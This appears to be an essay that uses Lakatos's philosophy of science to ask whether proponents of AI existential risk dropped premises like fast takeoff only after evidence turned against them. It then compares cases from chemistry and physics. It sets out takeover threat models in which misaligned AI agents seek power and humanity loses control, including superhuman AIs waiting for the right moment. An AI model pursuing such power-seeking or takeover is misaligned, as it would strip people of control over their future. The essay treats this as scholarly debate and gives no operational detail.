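# Naming the hard core of the AI risk case after contrary evidence

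## What the charge says and the terms it uses

The case for AI existential risk is the argument that AI systems more capable than people could permanently take control of the future from humanity, perhaps by killing everyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 2000 founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), developed an early version, mostly in blog posts, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom made the case at book length in *Superintelligence* (2014). Both made these arguments before the language models of the 2020s existed. Some proponents now say that certain premises of those arguments, chiefly a very rapid rise in AI capability and AIs built around an explicit numerical goal, were never essential to the conclusion. Critics answer that proponents noticed this only after evidence had emerged against those premises.

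In 2025 Yudkowsky responded to a draft of Clara Collier's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with MIRI's president Nate Soares. He said he does not believe his arguments depend on fast takeoff, a quick rise of AI from below human level to far above it. Collier disagreed in *More Was Possible* (2025), writing that without "some radical discontinuity" she found it very hard to believe either that doom is certain or that every attempt to prevent it must fail.

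Collier's objection rests on a charge about the order of three events. At $t_1$ proponents use a premise to reach their conclusion. At $t_2$ evidence arrives that conflicts with the premise. At $t_3$ they declare, for the first time, that the conclusion never needed it. For fast takeoff, Collier's dates would put $t_1$ mostly between 2005 and 2008, when Yudkowsky and others set out the basic story online, and $t_2$ in the recent years of language models, whose progress has followed fairly predictable scaling laws. The 2025 remark gives only the latest possible date for $t_3$. A single clear statement from before $t_2$ that the conclusion did not need the premise would refute the charge, however many people repeated it afterwards.

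Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make the complaint more broadly. Writing for Mechanize, the AI company whose work their critics call dangerous, they say that Yudkowsky and Soares respond to each new challenge by arguing that their theories "were always compatible with the new evidence". They think the two are either reinterpreting old claims or relying on claims that were vague enough to fit anything, and that the result is the same either way. The difference matters for the charge of ad hoc rescue, however. No observation can be an anomaly for a claim vague enough to fit all of them, so there is nothing to rescue such a claim from. A critic who alleges a rescue therefore has to show that the premise once had definite content.

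### Hard core, protective belt and the failed prediction

The vocabulary comes from Imre Lakatos (1922–1974), a Hungarian-born philosopher of science at the London School of Economics. He tried to repair Karl Popper's view that a scientific theory must be open to refutation and that scientists should drop it once refuted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) explains that good scientists do not behave this way. Copernican astronomy implies that the nearer stars shift slightly against the farther ones as the Earth orbits the Sun. Nobody detected the shift until 1838, nearly three centuries after Copernicus published, and by then astronomers had long accepted the theory.

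A bit of logic explains why they were entitled to. Let $H$ be the central theory and $A_1, \dots, A_n$ the auxiliary assumptions that anyone needs in order to get a prediction $O$ out of it:

1. If $H, A_1, \dots, A_n$ are all true, then $O$.
2. Not $O$.
3. Therefore at least one of $H, A_1, \dots, A_n$ is false.

Logicians call this form of inference modus tollens. It shows that at least one assumption in the group is false, but not which one. For example, Newton's laws alone don't predict where a planet will appear tonight. An astronomer also has to assume the positions, masses and velocities of the planets. If the prediction is wrong, the error could be in the laws or in any of those added assumptions.

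Lakatos's unit of appraisal is the research programme, a series of theories that share a *hard core* of claims that proponents decide not to give up. When a prediction fails, they instead change the auxiliary assumptions, which form a *protective belt* around the core. Lakatos called the rule against blaming the core the negative heuristic. The positive heuristic is a set of hints about how to develop the belt, such as looking for an unseen body when a planet strays from its predicted orbit. According to *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes* (2024), giving up the core means abandoning the programme.

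Lakatos judged a research programme by what its repairs produce, so defending one stubbornly is not in itself a fault. A programme is progressive if each new theory predicts facts that its predecessor did not, and some of those predictions come true. Otherwise it is degenerating. Astronomers found Neptune by looking for an unseen body that could explain why Uranus departed from its predicted orbit, but when they tried the same approach with Mercury, they found nothing. In this dispute, a repair is ad hoc if it lets a theory escape contrary evidence without adding new content that anyone could test and confirm.

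The AI dispute fits this scheme oddly. Collier recalls that Yudkowsky once predicted AIs would spend almost no time in the intellectual gap between a village idiot and Einstein. The prediction is nearly identical to the premise, so nobody needs to ask which assumption the contrary evidence counts against. People dispute whether that assumption belonged to the core or to the belt, which is hard to look up because Lakatos thought a core could form gradually.

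Losing a premise also does not refute a conclusion. If $H$ and $A$ together imply catastrophe and $A$ turns out false, that argument fails, but catastrophe may still follow from other premises. Auxiliary assumptions connect a core to anything observable, so a proponent who drops an assumption about takeoff speed without replacing it has a theory that predicts less about the years before superintelligence than it did before.

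### The argument in five premises

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, criticises the risk argument in a six-premise form that he takes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. With the first two premises merged, it runs:

1. By 2070 people will be able to build powerful AI agents, and will have strong incentives to do so.
2. Aligned agents of this kind, roughly those whose goals are acceptable to people, will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
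3. Some of the misaligned agents will seek power over people in high-impact ways.
4. The problem will grow until humanity as a whole has lost power.
5. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

The first argument in AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* also mentions neither a speed nor a utility function. The argument has four steps: people build agents, fail to give them goals compatible with human goals, and make them competent enough to gain power, and the agents then control the future.

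Carlsmith's version doesn't settle the matter for the defence, because it dates from 2021. It shows that someone could by then state the case without the disputed premises, but not whether Bostrom needed them in 2014. In *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, Adamczewski (2019) listed a discontinuous jump among the features of the argument in *Superintelligence* and reported that newer arguments had dropped it.

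A premise can also support a step that does not mention it. Step 3 usually rests on instrumental convergence, the thesis that power is useful for almost any goal and that many different agents will therefore pursue it. Thorstad points out that these are separate claims, and that many arguments from the first to the second assume agents that optimise goals roughly as an expected-utility maximiser does. If he is right, step 3 may depend on the premise that agents have a utility function of some sort.

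Speed comes in at step 4. If people can watch weak systems misbehave and repair them, anyone arguing for the risk has to explain why the repairs stop working. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks speakers' reasoning into numbered premises. In its account, the pessimist Roman Yampolskiy relies on the claim that existential risks, unlike cybersecurity failures, allow no second chance. That claim does not mention speed, and much of the dispute between Collier and her opponents is about whether it can be true without speed.

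### Three claims inside "fast takeoff"

Collier uses "fast takeoff" to mean that AI will pass "rapidly and sharply" from below human level to above it in most, if not all, kinds of intellectual work. This definition contains two claims, and people often add a third.

Authors who agree that takeoff will be fast can mean very different lengths of time. In a 2022 exchange with the researcher Ben Garfinkel, a defender of Yudkowsky counted anything from one week to ten years as the core premise of the classic arguments. The philosopher William MacAskill, commenting under *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, guessed that once AI fully automates AI research, the world will get three to five years' worth of progress, at current rates, in one year. He gave much larger explosions a probability of 10 to 20 per cent. His best guess is probably a fast takeoff by the 2022 standard,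 but it is rather modest by the standard of the old blog posts.

A discontinuity is a sudden jump above the earlier trend, and it is easy to confuse with fast growth. Suppose capability sat on a single scale and doubled at a steady rate, and superintelligence meant a hundred times the human level. Going from human level to superintelligence would take about 6.6 doublings. That is a little over three years if capability doubles every six months and under seven weeks if it doubles every week, but neither curve has a jump. Max Harms of MIRI makes the same point in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, his reply to the review. He says the forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027* extrapolated a predictable trend and arrived at an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AIs improve AI research and so improve themselves.

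The remaining claim is that one project or AI gets far enough ahead of all the others to dominate the world, a lead Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage. Harms sees no reason why several systems could not take off roughly in parallel, and he quotes Yudkowsky and Soares allowing for thousands of superhuman AIs that wait for the right moment.

These distinctions matter because the evidence counts against some versions of fast takeoff more than others. Predictable scaling laws count against a discontinuity, at least so far. AI systems have spent years between the village idiot and Einstein, which counts against a short crossing of the human range. Neither observation is much evidence about how long one project's lead could grow, or about how fast progress would be after AIs have taken over AI research entirely, which is the period MacAskill's estimate covers. A critic who says that "fast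 takeoff" has failed should specify which version they mean.

They also suggest that both sides of the opening exchange could be right, Yudkowsky in disowning fast takeoff and Collier in insisting on a discontinuity. Collier more or less granted this in the comments under *Contra Collier on IABIED*. She wrote that she had tried drafts with finer distinctions but had gone with the most extreme formulation, which she now agreed was not accurate. She stood by a narrower claim, that the book's scenario makes no sense without a pretty radical discontinuity between the first AGI (an AI of roughly human generality) and the systems before it.

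A real disagreement remains about step 4. Barnett and colleagues expect a long middle stage in which AIs can resist control in some circumstances but not others, much as Microsoft is hard to shut down yet cannot conquer the world. They expect people to learn from failures along the way. Harms compares superintelligence to an asteroid that humanity has one chance to deflect. Earlier experience with spaceflight helps, but a miss is still fatal however slowly the asteroid approaches, because it cannot be undone. The analogy captures irreversibility, but it assumes a single moment of impact, and Barnett and colleagues deny that AI development will contain one.

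### Two meanings of "utility function"

A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, higher for the outcomes an agent prefers. An expected-utility maximiser chooses the action $a$ for which

$$\sum_o P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

is largest, where $P(o \mid a)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ given the action.

In the literal reading, $U$ is a part of the machine, an internal score that engineers write in or training produces, and the system works to raise it. Older illustrations of AI risk often have this form. Thorstad quotes one by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an AI gives every living person tumours to speed up its trials, because its only aim is to cure cancer quickly. Thorstad concedes that such dramatic errors would be easy to understand if people had to hard-code goals as short instructions, but he doubts that anyone will have to. When he asked the language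 model GPT-4o whether it would pursue Russell's plan, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. That does not look like the output of a machine whose objective is a single sentence, though a chatbot's refusal is weak evidence about how a far more capable system would behave.

In the other reading, $U$ exists only in an observer's description of the agent. Suppose someone prefers apples to pears, pears to plums, and plums to apples, and will pay a penny for each swap to a fruit they prefer. A trader can repeat this cycle of swaps indefinitely and collect a penny each time. Coherence arguments generalise the example to conclude that an agent whose choices can't be exploited in such ways behaves *as if* it were maximising some utility function. Nothing inside the agent need correspond to $U$.

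The history of AI since 2008 affects some of these readings much more than others. Collier notes that the systems in Yudkowsky's old posts were hand-coded, while today's are produced by training on huge amounts of data. That is awkward for anyone who expected engineers to type in the goal. It doesn't affect the as-if reading, but this only partly helps the defence, because a description loose enough to fit both kinds of system may also be too loose to predict much. Current definitions often don't choose between the readings. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026), for example, counts a system as misaligned, in the sense relevant to AI takeover, if it "optimizes for undesirable effects in the real world", and a system could do that with or without a score inside it.

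### What a proponent can say in reply

Proponents have three respectable answers, and they are not interchangeable.

People who name the hard core of their case only after contrary evidence appears may be clarifying it. Those who write at length for a friendly audience seldom say which claims their argument depends on, and a critic's question can be the first occasion to do so. Harms says that one of the most useful things he got from Yudkowsky and Soares's book was seeing that their case doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. He adds that they deliberately chose a scenario in which the AIs cannot improve themselves much until after humanity has lost, to show this. Collier also clarified her position under pressure when she retreated to a narrower claim, and it would be silly to call that a rescue, though she did say openly that her earlier wording was wrong.

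Critics may also have misread the proponents. *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (Ngo 2019), a post that separated at least six arguments for the field, gave three possible explanations for the shift Ngo had noticed. One was that proponents had been misinterpreted, or had stressed some beliefs more than others, and only the emphasis had changed. Ngo thought the other two explanations would be weak evidence against the importance of AI safety. The misreading defence is now made on Yudkowsky's behalf. Critics say he regards present-day alignment research as irrelevant to superintelligence, and his defenders answer that he regards it as insufficient. MacAskill accepted the correction but asked how anyone could be so confident that the research is insufficient. That is a fair response, because a corrected reading can leave a bigger gap in the argument than the mistaken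 one did.

Finally, somebody may have found a better argument. Adamczewski credits Paul Christiano and Katja Grace, two AI researchers, with a version in which misaligned AIs gradually cause human values to lose control of the future, without a sudden jump. Ngo thought it was great when individuals changed their minds, and he didn't fault anyone for failing to get everything right the first time. But a proponent who gives this answer concedes that the old argument needed the premise, which the other two answers deny. The new argument then has to be judged on its own merits, and the confidence people formed because of the old one doesn't count in its favor.

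## What Lakatos wrote about when a core is chosen

If Lakatos required proponents to choose their hard core before contrary evidence arrived, then anyone who first named the core of the AI risk case in 2025 broke his rule, however good their reasons. If he didn't, critics need a different objection. He didn't make this question the main subject of any of the three papers in which he developed his scheme, so the answer has to come from scattered remarks, some in footnotes.

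Lakatos presented an early version of the scheme, *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1968), at a meeting of the Aristotelian Society in London. Much of it reappears in a longer 1970 paper, and a 1971 paper applies the scheme to the history of science. Both later papers are in *The methodology of scientific research programmes* (1978), which Lakatos's editors compiled after his death.

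### Evidence for a prior decision

In 1968 and again in 1970, Lakatos wrote that the continuity between successive theories grows out of a programme "adumbrated at the start". He also wrote that the core of the Newtonian programme, Newton's three laws of motion and his law of gravitation, is "irrefutable" by the "methodological decision" of its proponents. Proponents make such a decision at a particular time, and a rule against blaming the core can hardly guide them before they have picked one.

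One of Lakatos's case studies fits this picture well. In 1913 Niels Bohr published five postulates about the atom. One was that electrons radiate energy only when they pass between certain "stationary" states. Bohr proposed this even though the accepted theory of electromagnetism implied that orbiting electrons should lose energy continuously and that the atom should collapse. Lakatos treated the five postulates as the hard core of Bohr's programme, so in this case the core was published before most of the evidence that would test it.

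He also thought that scientists in a good programme plan its repairs in advance. Newton began with one point-like planet going round a fixed, point-like sun. He then let both bodies move round their common centre of gravity, added more planets, turned the points into balls, set the balls spinning and allowed the planets to pull on one another. Lakatos argued that Newton must have known the early models were false and must have foreseen most of their replacements. In the 1971 paper Lakatos wrote that a programme turns anomalies into successes "according to a preconceived plan".

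These remarks are weaker evidence than they seem. To adumbrate something is to sketch it in outline, which is much less than listing the core. The remark about decision explains why a core is safe from refutation. For Popper, some claims escape refutation because of their logical form. For example, no single observation can contradict the claim that every natural process has some clockwork mechanism behind it, because the mechanism might be hidden. Newton's laws are not like that, but Lakatos held that Newtonians could treat them as irrefutable simply by deciding to (the philosopher Alan Musgrave later disputed whether they did so in practice). Lakatos did not say when they had to make that decision. The phrase "provisional decision" in the 1971 paper implies that proponents can reverse the decision, but it doesn't specify when they must make it.

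Even the Bohr case is weaker than it looks, because Bohr didn't call the postulates he published in 1913 a hard core. Lakatos gave them that label more than fifty years later, when he already knew how the programme had turned out.

### Evidence against it

Lakatos addressed this most directly in a 1970 footnote. An actual hard core, he wrote, develops slowly, through a long preliminary process of trial and error, and does not emerge "fully armed like Athene from the head of Zeus". He said he would not discuss that process in the paper. The 1968 version of the passage has no such note, so he seems to have added it to correct an impression that the earlier wording gave.

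How much Lakatos concedes in the footnote depends on the word "preliminary". If the trial and error comes before the core starts to function as one, proponents may still have to settle the core before they can protect it from its first serious anomaly. Lakatos rules out a core chosen all at once, but not one settled early. But trial and error means discarding what fails, so proponents presumably drop some candidates from a forming core because the evidence went against them, and Lakatos didn't seem to mind.

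A passage in the 1968 paper is more helpful to proponents. Scientists never write out all their assumptions, so any list of their premises has to end in "etc." When a prediction fails, somebody may take a premise out of the "etc.", state it for the first time and blame it for the failure. Lakatos compared this to a target that is "shaped while the arrow is already in the air". His example is the chemist William Prout's theory that all atoms are compounds of hydrogen, so that atomic weights must be whole numbers. Jean Stas measured the atomic weight of chlorine as 35.5. This contradicts the theory only if chlorine, as Stas prepared it, is a pure element, and nobody had thought to list that as a premise.

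So Lakatos would not have been surprised that proponents of the AI risk case had never listed their premises until a critic pressed them. But he was describing how a hidden assumption comes to light. Proponents who declare their hard core late do nearly the reverse, because they claim that their case never depended on a visible assumption. Lakatos did allow that people delete premises as well as add them while they argue. In either case he wanted the result to be a progressive shift, which deleting a premise doesn't bring about by itself.

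In the 1971 paper, Lakatos goes further and lets a historian say long after the event what a programme contained. Prout never stated the programme that bears his name, which included a plan to overthrow the chemical methods that yielded fractional atomic weights. He denied that there were any anomalies and claimed that chlorine weighed exactly 36. Lakatos nevertheless credited the plan to the "Proutian programme", which he distinguished from Prout's own. He also said that a historian should include electron spin in Bohr's programme because it fits naturally into the original outline, although Bohr may not have thought of it in 1913. People can often judge a programme's content, as well as its success, only with hindsight.

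Lakatos called this kind of history a rational reconstruction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it uses a theory of rationality to present an episode as a series of reasonable responses to the problem the scientists faced. The scientists' private beliefs go in the footnotes, if anywhere. Applied to AI risk, this approach gives less weight to personal testimony. Whether Yudkowsky thought in 2008 that fast takeoff was essential would matter less than whether his published arguments needed it.

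### Three ways to read him

These passages leave room for at least three readings, and they treat a late declaration very differently.

- **Fixed in advance.** Proponents must settle the core before the anomaly. A late declaration then has no force. If they relied on a premise and never marked it as optional, it belongs to the core, and losing it sinks the programme. They could escape this only by admitting that they had no core yet, and so were still doing what Lakatos called immature science, a patchwork of trial and error.
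- **Gradual hardening.** The core may take shape over years, but not in response to the anomaly. A late declaration is acceptable if it reports a change that was already under way, for instance if proponents had been writing versions of the argument without the premise before the evidence turned. If the anomaly was the only reason for the declaration, it is a rescue.
- **Content only.** The date of the declaration is irrelevant. Proponents earn no penalty for lateness and no credit for having tidied up. A judge looks at what the remaining theory predicts, and at whether any new part of it comes true.

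The readings differ most over a programme whose supporters name its core late and which then does well. This is cheating if the core must be fixed in advance, but there is nothing wrong with it on the content-only reading. Lakatos's rules for repairing theories are a better guide to what he would have said than his remarks about how cores form, because he worked out the rules in much more detail.

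### Repairs that add nothing

Lakatos measured the empirical content of a theory by what it forbids. A theory that forbids more observable states of affairs has more content, because there are more ways in which it could turn out wrong. By 1971 he distinguished three kinds of ad hoc hypothesis:

- *ad hoc₁*: it has no more content than the theory it replaces, so it predicts nothing new.
- *ad hoc₂*: it does predict something new, but none of the new predictions is confirmed.
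- *ad hoc₃*: it predicts something new, and some of that is confirmed, but it is no part of the programme's plan, the positive heuristic.

Lakatos gave Galileo's idea that earthly objects naturally move in circles as an instance of ad hoc₁, since it forbade nothing that the theories of the day didn't already forbid. His example of ad hoc₂ is the proposal by Hendrik Lorentz and George FitzGerald that bodies contract as they move through the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. They wanted to explain why Albert Michelson and Edward Morley had failed to detect the Earth's motion through it. Popper dismissed the proposal as untestable, but Lakatos pointed out that experimenters had tested FitzGerald's version and it had failed. For ad hoc₃ he chose Max Planck's radiation formula of 1900, which corrected the experimental data and was on the right track. Planck disliked it because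 it was a lucky guess unconnected to any larger theory, and he began looking for its physical meaning on the day he formulated it.

When critics accuse AI risk proponents of an ad hoc rescue, they usually mean ad hoc₁ or ad hoc₂. A bare late declaration falls under ad hoc₁ almost automatically. Let $C$ be the claims that a proponent still holds, $P$ the premise now said to be inessential, and $F(T)$ the set of observable outcomes that a theory $T$ forbids. Anything that $C$ forbids on its own, it also forbids together with $P$, so

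$$F(C) \subseteq F(C \wedge P).$$

To make progress, a proponent therefore has to replace $P$ with a new premise $Q$ such that $C \wedge Q$ rules out something that $C \wedge P$ allowed.

Lakatos was hardest on repairs that remove a conflict by changing what words mean. He wrote that a new theory offering only a "content-decreasing" reinterpretation resolves the contradiction in a merely semantic and unscientific way. In his example, a theory implies that a thread which can bear one pound will break under a two-pound weight, but the thread doesn't break. Somebody might suggest that a magnet in the ceiling was holding the weight up, which anyone can check by looking for the magnet. Somebody else might say that it was a "superthread" and that superthreads never break, which gives us nothing further to look for. Widening "fast takeoff" until it covered any pace of progress that might be observed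 would be the same kind of repair.

Changes of meaning are not always empty, however. Prout's whole-number rule survived chlorine because in the 1910s Ernest Rutherford's school changed the meaning of "pure element" so that two pure elements could behave identically in every chemical reaction and still be separable by physical methods. Lakatos called this a "concept-stretching expansion" of the programme and praised it highly. It came almost a century after Prout's paper, long after the anomaly, and it altered a term in the core itself. Unlike the superthread, it gave experimenters reason to expect a separation that chemists had thought impossible.

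The rules also allow people to keep a theory despite an anomaly that nobody can explain. Lakatos said that it doesn't matter much whether people call such cases refutations or exceptions, as long as they keep treating them as genuine problems. By this standard, a proponent may say that AI progress has been more gradual than expected, that this is a problem for the old account, and that nobody has yet solved it. The ban is on making the problem disappear by rewording.

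Each new theory in a progressive series must also have at least as much content as the *unrefuted* content of the one before, a requirement that people who drop a premise could easily overlook. A proponent who gives up $P$ can give up the predictions that failed, but the new theory has to recover any unrefuted predictions that $P$ supported. For example, if fast takeoff was also the reason to expect no useful warning from weaker systems, a proponent who drops it but still expects no warning needs another reason.

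### When proponents may give up a core

Lakatos wrote that if a programme stops anticipating novel facts, its hard core "may crumble" and its proponents might have to abandon it. He disagreed with the French mathematician Henri Poincaré, who thought that scientists could keep some basic principles for ever, as conventions.

Later in the 1970 paper, Lakatos added that degeneration alone is not a sufficient reason to eliminate a programme, because a programme in trouble may recover. The objective reason is a rival that explains everything the old programme got right and predicts more. Bohr's programme was replaced in this way. By the 1920s its proponents were adding one ad hoc assumption after another, and wave mechanics, which Louis de Broglie started in 1924, explained Bohr's conditions and led to a new experimental discovery.

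In these passages Lakatos wrote about eliminating a core as a whole, along with the plan for building a belt around it. He didn't describe removing one claim from the core and keeping the rest. So if fast takeoff was in the core, proponents who openly give it up now have a different programme with the same conclusion, whereas dropping it from the belt would be routine. This is why it matters so much to proponents whether the premise was in the core, and why it is awkward that there was no rule for deciding this at the time.

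### Kuhn's demand for criteria usable at the time

The philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn objected to this sort of hindsight. In *Reflections on my Critics*, he demanded criteria that people could use "at the time" to tell a degenerating programme from a progressive one. Without them, he said, Lakatos had told us nothing. Paul Feyerabend made a related objection, that what looks like decline may be the start of a much longer advance. Since Lakatos set no time limit for a recovery, Feyerabend concluded that Lakatos's standards were "verbal ornaments".

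Lakatos replied that he did supply criteria, and that both critics had confused appraising a programme with advising people what to do. In another reply, which cites the same page of Kuhn, he compared his position with the work of the logician Alfred Tarski, which lets people judge whether a mathematical proof is valid but doesn't tell them how to find one. Lakatos held that scientists may rationally stay with a degenerating programme until a rival overtakes it, and even afterwards. He wrote that it is rational to play a risky game but irrational to deceive oneself about the risk. Scientists also may not deny the programme's "poor public record". He added that journal editors should refuse their papers and research foundations should refuse them money.

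This answers part of the objection. A judge can check immediately whether a repair adds content by comparing what the old and new versions forbid. Finding out whether any of the new content is confirmed may take an indefinite time, as Lakatos admitted. The judgement about novelty can also change. Bohr's theory implied a formula for the spectral lines of hydrogen that Johann Balmer had already found, so it seemed to explain something old. Lakatos thought the formula came to count as a new fact, about the energies of electrons, once Bohr's programme had proved itself. A judge can therefore always give a score, but should expect to revise it.

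The reply doesn't address which claims belong to the core. Lakatos gave a test for progress that people can at least begin to apply straight away, but he gave no test for core membership, and in the 1971 paper he relied on hindsight. Kuhn's complaint still stands on this point, which matters most for a late declaration because nobody can tell whether a proponent has moved a premise from core to belt without knowing where it was before.

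Kuhn also disliked Lakatos's use of hindsight. He said a historian would not include in a narrative a factual report that he knew to be false. Lakatos put the improved story in the text and used footnotes to tell the reader how the actual history had "misbehaved". Whether or not that is good history, it suggests a fair standard for proponents of the AI risk case. Somebody who now restates the case without fast takeoff is offering a rational reconstruction. They may do so at any time, but they should include a footnote saying where the original argument used the premise.

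### Which reading the texts support

The content-only reading fits best, provided that "timing is irrelevant" refers to when a core is declared and not to when predictions are made. Lakatos wrote that when a theory conflicts with an observation, we do not have to decide which ingredients are problematic and which are safe. We try to replace any of them, and we call an ingredient falsified if we manage to replace it progressively. He also saw nothing wrong with brilliant scientists packing whatever they liked into a favourite programme around a sacred core, so long as they kept expanding it successfully. Neither remark gives much weight to when the core was declared.

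Lakatos noted that the same theories and evidence can make up a progressive or a degenerating shift, depending on their order. Followers of Copernicus predicted the phases of Venus. Followers of Tycho Brahe, who kept the Earth at rest, could explain them only afterwards, and Lakatos thought this made a real difference to the merits of the two programmes. A proponent who drops fast takeoff and then points out that the remaining theory is consistent with gradual progress is in the position of Tycho's followers, and the theory gets no credit for fitting what was already known.

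The reading that requires a core fixed in advance has the least support. The word "decision" is nearly its only support, and the footnote about Athene and the treatment of Prout both count against it. It also needs a date for the anomaly, which is hard to supply. Astronomers accepted the odd motion of Mercury as an anomaly eighty-five years before they accepted it as a falsification of Newton's theory.

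Gradual hardening is a good description of how Lakatos thought cores form, but he did not make it a rule, and he never forbade people to shape a core in response to evidence. There is still a reason to want such a rule, because if proponents could choose a new core whenever they liked, the instruction not to blame the core would forbid nothing. Lakatos guarded against this with the idea of ad hoc₃, which counts a programme as degenerating, even when it predicts novel facts, if it does so by patching and not through a "coherent, pre-planned positive heuristic". A programme whose proponents keep swapping premises as each one fails would probably count as degenerating in this sense. But Lakatos also allowed for what he called a creative shift in the plan, such as the principle that Wolfgang Pauli added to Bohr's programme to account for missing spectral lines. Nobody had planned it, but Lakatos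 welcomed it because it explained the gaps and anticipated facts then unknown.

A critic who relies on Lakatos therefore can't fault a proponent just for when they declared the core. The critic can say that a declaration alone adds no content, whenever it is made, and can ask what the theory has predicted since. Lakatos asked Marxists, "What novel fact has Marxism predicted since, say, 1917?" The critic can also object if the declaration is false. Lakatos wanted the scores of rival programmes to be "recorded and publicly displayed at all times", and people who falsely deny having relied on a premise are altering that record. Whether anyone has done this with fast takeoff or utility functions depends on what they wrote and when.

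## Cores named late in chemistry, physics, economics and international relations

Lakatos named most of the hard cores he wrote about, usually long after the scientists had died, so naming a core late is not unusual. The precedents are more useful for showing why people accepted some cores named late and disputed others.

### Chlorine and the whole-number rule

The physician William Prout claimed anonymously in 1815 that the atomic weights of pure elements are whole numbers. According to Lakatos, his supporters discredited one accepted way of purifying elements after another, but chlorine remained an exception. In 1860 Stas, who had measured its atomic weight at about 35.5, concluded that Prout's law had no foundation. The Swiss chemist Jean Marignac accepted that Stas's experiments were exact, but replied that the methods themselves might still be imperfect.

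Some chemists kept the idea of a common building block and made the block smaller. If the unit is half a hydrogen atom, then 35.5 is a whole number of units, and when other elements refused to fit, people tried a quarter. Each step made the claim easier to satisfy. Suppose that measurements are accurate to within 0.05 and the unit is $u$. An atomic weight picked at random will then agree with the theory with probability

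$$\frac{2 \times 0.05}{u}$$

If a measured atomic weight fits Prout's hypothesis when it falls within 0.05 of a multiple of the unit, then 10 per cent of possible weights fit when the unit is a whole hydrogen atom, 20 per cent when it is a half and 40 per cent when it is a quarter. A chemist who said in 1860 that the size of the unit had never been essential to Prout's idea would have saved the idea by making it compatible with more possible measurements.

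William Crookes, an English chemist, tried something better in 1886. He suggested that some measured weights were only averages, and he proposed definite theories about how to separate the ingredients. Those theories were false, but they did tell chemists what to look for. James Clerk Maxwell had already argued against the general idea in 1871. If some hydrogen molecules were heavier than others, he said, people could separate them, and nobody could. (Hydrogen does have a heavier form, which Harold Urey discovered in 1931.)

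The answer came after 1910, with the change that Rutherford's school made to the idea of a pure element. Frederick Soddy, who developed it with Rutherford, called the chemically identical variants of an element isotopes. Natural chlorine is about 76 per cent chlorine-35 and 24 per cent chlorine-37, and

$$0.76 \times 35 + 0.24 \times 37 \approx 35.5.$$

Stas had measured a mixture correctly. Soddy compared such work to finding the average weight of a collection of bottles, some of them full and some more or less empty.

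Little of Prout's claim survived in its original form. Physicists kept the idea that atoms contain whole numbers of a few common parts, but gave up the rule that a chemically purified element must have a whole-number weight. They also gave up hydrogen as the exact unit, because nuclei contain neutrons as well as protons, and these lose mass when they bind together. A helium atom weighs about 0.7 per cent less than four hydrogen atoms. So anyone who says that Prout was right all along is choosing, with hindsight, which part of his claim to call the core.

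That choice has caused little trouble, because the surviving part made a risky prediction that turned out nearly true. When Francis Aston separated isotopes with his mass spectrograph around 1920, their weights were very close to whole numbers. Lakatos concluded that it had never been rational to eliminate the programme. He also admitted that the decisive step was a by-product of a quite different line of research, and that Prout's followers never thought of trying, for example, a powerful centrifuge.

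### Clairaut's change to the law of gravity

In the 1740s, some of the best mathematicians in Europe were ready to change Newton's law of gravitation, which is Lakatos's standard example of a claim that scientists had placed beyond refutation.

The Moon's orbit is roughly an ellipse, and the ellipse itself slowly turns, so that its nearest and farthest points go round the Earth in about nine years. Newton had accounted for only half of this motion. Alexis Clairaut kept getting a period of eighteen years, and on 15 November 1747 he told a public meeting of the Academy of Sciences in Paris that the law needed an extra term. According to Bodenmann (2010), in *The 18th-century battle over lunar motion*, Clairaut's version had the form

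$$F \propto \frac{1}{r^2} + \frac{k}{r^3},$$

where $r$ is the distance between the two bodies. Relative to the main term, the correction is $k/r$. The Sun is about 390 times as far from the Earth as the Moon is, so a correction that mattered for the Moon would be 390 times less important for the Earth's own orbit.

Other Newtonians reacted in different ways. The naturalist Buffon defended the inverse square on metaphysical grounds. Leonhard Euler agreed that the law needed correcting, and had said so to the Berlin Academy that June, but he objected that Clairaut's term would be too large at Mercury's short distance from the Sun. Jean d'Alembert kept the law and supposed that a magnetic force also acted on the Moon. Lakatos's negative heuristic recommends this kind of response, but d'Alembert was wrong about the force.

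On 17 May 1749 Clairaut withdrew his proposal to alter the inverse-square law of gravity. He had found that the law gave the right answer once he included some small terms he had left out of his approximation. The historian William Whewell wrote that Clairaut discovered this only by working out the consequences of his altered law. Euler, who had heard about the retraction second-hand, got the St Petersburg academy to set the question for its next prize, which he helped judge. When Clairaut's entry reached him in 1751, he spent a month checking the calculations, then wrote his own lunar theory, which kept the inverse-square law.

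Merz (1906), a history of nineteenth-century thought, counts Clairaut among the earliest Newtonians in the Academy, so he was not an outsider attacking Newton. Alan Musgrave cited proposals to change the form of Newton's law of gravitation as evidence that Newtonians had not decided to treat it as irrefutable. Allan (2016), in *Imre Lakatos: A Critical Appraisal*, accepts this and offers another reason why the law lasted. Anything that spreads evenly from a point, including light, weakens with the square of the distance, because the area of a sphere grows with the square of its radius. A modified law might have fitted the Moon's motion but would have lost this explanation.

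Musgrave's argument seems right about Clairaut and Euler, but not about Buffon, and d'Alembert is a borderline case. In 1748 Newtonians disagreed about whether the inverse-square law belonged to the core. Similarly, a single proponent of the AI risk case who announces its core may not speak for the others. Even in the 1820s, the astronomer Friedrich Bessel suggested that gravity might vary with the kind of body, as a way to explain the odd motion of Uranus, until experiments ruled this out.

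### Who named the core of general equilibrium theory

General equilibrium theory is the study of how prices could balance supply and demand in every market at once. Léon Walras set out the basic model in 1874. In the early 1950s Kenneth Arrow, Gérard Debreu and Lionel McKenzie proved that, under stated assumptions, such prices exist. *Rise and Fall of the Walrasian Program in Economics* dates the theory's wide acceptance among economists to the late 1950s.

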